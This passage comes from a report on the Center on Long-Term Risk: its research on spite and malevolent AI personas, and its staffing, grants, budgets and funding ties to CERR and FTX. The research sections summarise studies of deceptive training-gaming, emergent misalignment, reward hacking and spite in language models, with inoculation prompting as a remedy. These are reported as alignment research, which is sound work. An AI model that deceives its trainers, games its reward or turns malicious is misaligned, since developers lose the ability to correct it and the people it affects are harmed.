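This is also the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that developers who cannot give a system the right goals can still prevent a particular bad one. A system might learn rough motivations early in training that later become lasting goals. Researchers would then need to predict both which motivations the system will learn and which goals will develop from them. Alternatively, the early stages might hardly matter, and the goals might depend on what the training rewards and on the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to find. Choosing less hostile rewards might then help, unless networks tend towards deception, in which a system with other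 goals behaves well only to get through training. Macé and colleagues did not know which account was right. They thought the work worth some effort because existing knowledge did not rule out success and some of the measures might require few resources.

Reducing spite could also backfire if rivals offered worse deals to an aligned system that seemed less willing to fight. The three researchers expected this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is. Overall, they thought reducing spite was only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

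### Harmful traits in language models

CLR next wanted to measure such traits in existing systems. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed to identify the properties of AI systems that make s-risks more likely, design ways to detect them, and test current models for them. The main concern was still suffering that AI systems deliberately cause during conflict.

CLR then turned from measuring harmful traits to studying how they arise. CLR's *2025 Plans* listed three candidates for its main research agenda: how "personas" develop in language models, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and the use of AI for strategy research. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to go together, so training a model to show one of them may bring out the rest. CLR chose personas, and *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) described malicious personas and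 ways to prevent them as the focus of CLR's empirical work.

Much of that work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. According to its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the paper that first described this effect. It also contributed to a paper in which models became misaligned after learning from examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring to score highly without doing what the developers wanted.

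The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* notes that models sometimes "turn evil" after training on nothing worse than unpopular aesthetic preferences. This supports the worry that harmful traits can arise without any developer intending them. It is much weaker evidence that a model could acquire a lasting wish to cause suffering, since a model can act out a malicious character without having a stable goal. Stronger evidence would be a model that gave something up to make others suffer, did so in many settings and kept doing it after further training.

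CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it afterwards. The model can then learn the behaviour as a way of following an unusual instruction, so training changes its general character less. The AI company Anthropic found that the method prevented reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment.

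In an experiment closer to the question CLR raised in 2020, staff investigated whether models become spiteful after reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A player trying to maximize its own payoff in these games behaves exactly like one trying to minimize its opponent's, so both earn the same reward. The two can behave differently in other games. Given a choice between 5 points for each player and 4 for itself with none for the other, a selfish player takes the 5 and a spiteful one takes the 4. CLR had not published the results when it reviewed the year.

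The published work has mostly been about the broader question of how to train some traits into a model without introducing others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes five publications from the persona project in the first half of the year. All five address this question, and none has "spite" or "sadism" in its title. But staff had recently decided to narrow the project to malevolent personas and were preparing a new agenda for it.

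## Staff, grants and money, and what became of the plans

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent much of 2020 finding people for its research on bargaining and malevolence. In their self-assessment, staff concluded that the year's successes were mostly in building up the group and in internal research, and much less in published work. CLR called 2020 "a year of transition" and expected to publish more in 2021.

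### Recruitment and grants in 2020

CLR hired six people for its research team: Alex Lyzhov, Emery Cooper, Daniel Kokotajlo and Julian Stastny as full-time researchers, Maxime Riché as a research engineer, and Jia Yuan Loke as a part-time research assistant. By December, CLR's staff amounted to about ten full-time positions, and it was waiting for an answer to a seventh offer.

Many of the recruits came through a new summer fellowship. CLR received 67 applications for the three-month programme and made 11 offers. All 11 were accepted, but two people postponed until 2021, leaving nine fellows in the first year. CLR attributed at least four hires and two grants directly to the programme. This is a high yield for such a small group, although it measures recruitment rather than research.

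Torges also reported that the CLR Fund, which CLR keeps separate from its own budget, had made three grants to help junior researchers build their skills. The center's public list of the fund's grants, *CLR Fund*, gives the amounts. Anthony DiGiovanni, a doctoral student in statistics, got about $36,000 in 2020, which replaced a teaching job of about 15 hours a week. Rory Svarc got about $28,500 to study economics in London without having to work full time. Johannes Treutlein got about $120,000 for a master's degree in computer science in Toronto, including extra living costs after the pandemic delayed the start.

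The fund paid out about $286,000 in total that year. Most of the rest went to Kaj Sotala, for research on the mind as a collection of interacting agents, and to Animal Ethics, a charity concerned with the suffering of wild animals. Treutlein and Sotala had both worked for CLR. Two of the three fund managers knew Treutlein as a colleague, considered the conflict of interest and decided to go ahead. They said that grants within their existing network were particularly cost-effective for them to make. This makes sense for a fund with little staff time, but it favours people the managers already know.

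Jonas Vollmer, CLR's director, left in June, and CLR was still trying out a successor in December. The chief operating officer and a part-time operations analyst also left, so operations was the only part of the organisation that shrank. Torges took over some of their work.

CLR ran three research workshops in 2019, but the pandemic prevented those planned for 2020. It did not move them online because staff lacked the time and thought a virtual workshop would be much less valuable. Staff instead gave talks at seven organisations, including OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

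### The budget and the appeal

The Center on Long-Term Risk's budget nearly doubled and its savings fell compared with the figures it had published a year earlier.

| | Plans for 2020 | Plans for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $994,000 | $1,830,000 |
| Expected full-time positions | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| Reserves the previous autumn | $1,305,000 | $950,000 |
| Months the reserves would last | 15 | about 6.5 |
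| Fundraising target | $185,000, to reach 18 months | $550,000, to reach 12 months |
| Stretch goal | $700,000, to reach 24 months | $1,500,000, to reach 18 months |

The budget per position stayed at about $134,000, so the whole increase came from a bigger team. At the 2020 rate of spending, the remaining $950,000 would have lasted more than 11 months. More than half of the fall in CLR's safety margin therefore came from planned growth, and the rest from money it had already spent.

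CLR appealed for $550,000, although twelve months at its 2021 budget would cost $1,830,000, which was $880,000 more than it had. For 2020, the same subtraction gives $186,000, almost exactly what CLR asked for. CLR was probably counting on about $330,000 from elsewhere for 2021, but Torges did not explain the difference. One likely source was the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new Swiss nonprofit that had agreed to pay roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. With CERR's commitments, CLR expected its reserves to last 7.3 months. It could not draw on the $576,879 in the CLR Fund, because that money was for grants to others.

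On the forum, a reader asked whether CLR got money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and if not, why not. The reply was that the fund concentrates on helping new projects start, and that CLR, being larger and more established, was a better fit for funders who specialise in large organisations. This division of labour is reasonable, but it left CLR dependent on a handful of big donors.

### How the plans for 2021 turned out

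CLR carried out most of its plans to attract and train people. In February and March 2021 it ran two introductory seminars on s-risks, with about fifteen participants each. The second summer fellowship had 14 fellows, three of whom joined the staff permanently. Fellows who answered a survey gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the programme to a friend. CLR knew less about what its career advice achieved, because it did not yet evaluate this systematically. In its review of the year, CLR said that its belief that the s-risk community was growing rested on "impressions rather than hard data".

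CLR's research was less focused than planned. It had expected its publications in the first half of 2021 to be mainly about bargaining failures between AI systems. Judging by their titles, only four of the twelve staff publications that year were mainly about conflict or cooperation between AI systems. These include the paper on AI agents with different standards of fairness and a post by Torges on the governance side of the problem. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote six of the others, mostly on forecasting and how to reason about AI progress.

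CLR had also wanted a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for each priority area. By the end of 2021 it had reorganised around three lead researchers, but only Clifton had a group. Cooper worked alone, and Kokotajlo had one research assistant.

Grantmaking grew, as CLR had intended. The CLR Fund paid out more than $500,000 in 2021. Nearly half of this was a single grant of $251,060 to the University of Michigan, where the computer scientist Michael Wellman was to develop methods for designing and testing bargaining agents. The fund managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was worth the risk.

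CLR influenced much larger sums as an adviser to CERR. Partly on CLR's recommendations, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, and invested in Anthropic. The $18 million for the foundation and the lab is about ten times CLR's budget for the year. Three CLR staff members set up the foundation, and Lewis Hammond, a 2021 fellow, later joined them.

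CLR can claim only part of the credit for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which says it was publicly announced in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote that the foundation resulted from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, since CERR could have found the idea in the paper and asked CLR for advice on it, but they make it hard to know what CERR would have done without CLR.

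CLR was "ambivalent" about its advisory work. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had failed to investigate whole cause areas and types of intervention systematically. Staff had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through people they already knew. In its plans for 2021, CLR had promised instead to base grants on investigations of specific fields.

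CLR also clearly failed to carry out its planned outside evaluation, for which it had considered surveys, interviews and close assessment of particular papers. It did none of this in 2021, saying that it lacked capacity and that its unusual priorities made such evaluation difficult anyway. A year later it relied on submitting papers to journals and conferences and asking other researchers to comment on drafts. Both methods can catch errors in research, but reviewers at a machine-learning conference don't usually judge whether the work reduces s-risks.

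In 2022 CLR published some testimonials, which come closer to addressing that point. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group, was glad somebody was doing CLR's job and thought CLR had occasionally made a little progress. But he also thought it was spending effort on "obvious dead-ends". Kokotajlo, who had left for OpenAI by then, considered CLR the best place in the world for thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation. CLR chose which testimonials to print, so even the mixed ones can't replace a review.

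### The machine-learning lab and the academic institute

In its December 2020 post, CLR suggested two larger projects. One was to spin off a machine-learning lab to research the safety of systems with several AI agents. The lab might attract people who would not apply to CLR. The other was an institute at a university, perhaps for work on decision theory and AI. It would have more prestige than an independent group but less research freedom. CLR was already in touch with several universities.

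Neither project appears in CLR's reviews of 2021, 2022 or 2025. The closest result is the Carnegie Mellon lab, which CLR helped to set up. Vincent Conitzer, who leads it, had developed the theory of safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld, a former researcher at CLR's predecessor. In 2021 the CLR Fund gave Oesterheld $100,000 for his doctoral studies, at a time when he expected to move to the new lab. The lab therefore serves much of the purpose of the proposed institute, but it belongs to the university, and CERR paid for it.

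At the end of 2021, after a year of rapid growth, CLR still had no direct measure for reducing s-risks that it was ready to recommend with confidence. It considered its best ideas either "indirect", such as doing more research or building capacity, or "non-robust", meaning that they needed more research before anyone acted on them. Staff had spent much of the year discussing how attempts to shape the long-term future could do serious unintended harm. The lack of a measure to recommend fits CLR's argument that finding out what works is valuable in itself, but that argument becomes weaker the longer the search goes on without a result.

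### Dependence on CERR

CLR's finances looked better at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. It had net assets of 2.07 million Swiss francs (about $2.3 million), enough for 8.8 months of a much larger budget. That total included about 1.2 million francs that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, had yet to pay, and about 270,000 from CERR. The remaining 602,000 francs would have lasted about two and a half months. CERR also granted CLR about $1.24 million, two-thirds of CLR's original budget for 2021. CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties without this support.

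CERR was founded in 2019. According to the edit history of the EA Forum's page on the organisation, its assets were around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it hard to sell. By July 2022, when it took the name Polaris Ventures, the figure had fallen to around $200 million. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

Much of this money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the charity, was one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. According to his lawyer, Donnelly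 asked to exchange $562,000 of his salary for 11.2 million FTT. FTX sent the tokens to the charity as a grant at his request.

At the opening price, those tokens were worth $11.2 million, twenty times what Donnelly had given up for them. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. The news site CryptoPotato, relaying the same report, wrote that most of the charity's wealth came from this transfer. The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

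CLR also had other ties to its funder. Donnelly chaired CLR's board in 2021 and 2022, and Vollmer and David Althaus, the co-author of the post on malevolent actors, both served on it. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, an extract from Swiss company records printed in June 2026, lists Donnelly as president of the funder's board, Althaus as vice-president and Vollmer as a board member. It gives no appointment dates, so it does not show how long the roles overlapped. CLR staff were meanwhile advising the funder on its grants. Such ties are common in a small field, and CLR was open about its advisory role. But the ties make CERR's support weak evidence that independent donors thought highly of CLR's work. The grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are better evidence.

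### From the 2022 shortfall to 2026

CLR had moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. A year later it was short of money. CLR announced in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) that, to make its reserves last six months, it had cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30% and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. It blamed unnamed "recent events", most likely the bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022.

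The Center on Long-Term Risk now sought at least $750,000, which would extend its reserves to nine months and give it time to apply to a large funder. Reaching twelve months would require $2.17 million, about four times what it had asked for in 2020 to reach the same level. A reader asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its targets. CLR answered that this could happen only if it suddenly became insolvent, which it thought very unlikely.

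CLR survived, but its leadership changed. Clifton, who had become executive director, stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke then led the empirical research. All three successors came up through the summer fellowship, which has probably done more to keep the organization going than anything else CLR started in 2020. Cook was a fellow in 2021 and Taylor in 2022, and Warncke received a small CLR Fund grant in 2024 before joining as a fellow.

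Staff departures in 2024 and 2025 left little time for building a wider community of people interested in s-risks. CLR still ran the fellowship in 2025 and received a record number of applications, but it took only four fellows so that each would get close supervision. For 2026, CLR sought $400,000 to keep 12 months of reserves and pay for expansion. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a researcher to study when intervening against s-risks is safe, and a coordinator to revive the community work, and to spend part of the money on computing.

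By then, CLR had moved somewhat closer to practical measures. Staff had started drafting policies that would make AI companies' future systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and planned to turn these policies into concrete requests in 2026. They remained cautious, as in 2021, and were still studying how such proposals could backfire.

The CLR Fund has become very small. Its public list shows one grant for 2025, $1,300 for research on emergent misalignment, and two in the first three months of 2026, for $5,000 and £1,200. The increase in grantmaking that CLR planned in 2020 did not last, at least in its own fund.

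As of October 2026, CLR was a London charity with its own board of trustees. Its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, ceased operations in 2025. CLR's *Transparency* page lists its funders as individual donors and four institutions: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Macroscopic gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Macroscopic's priorities include preventing conflict through cooperative AI and keeping malevolent people from misusing AI, which closely match the two focus areas CLR chose for 2021.
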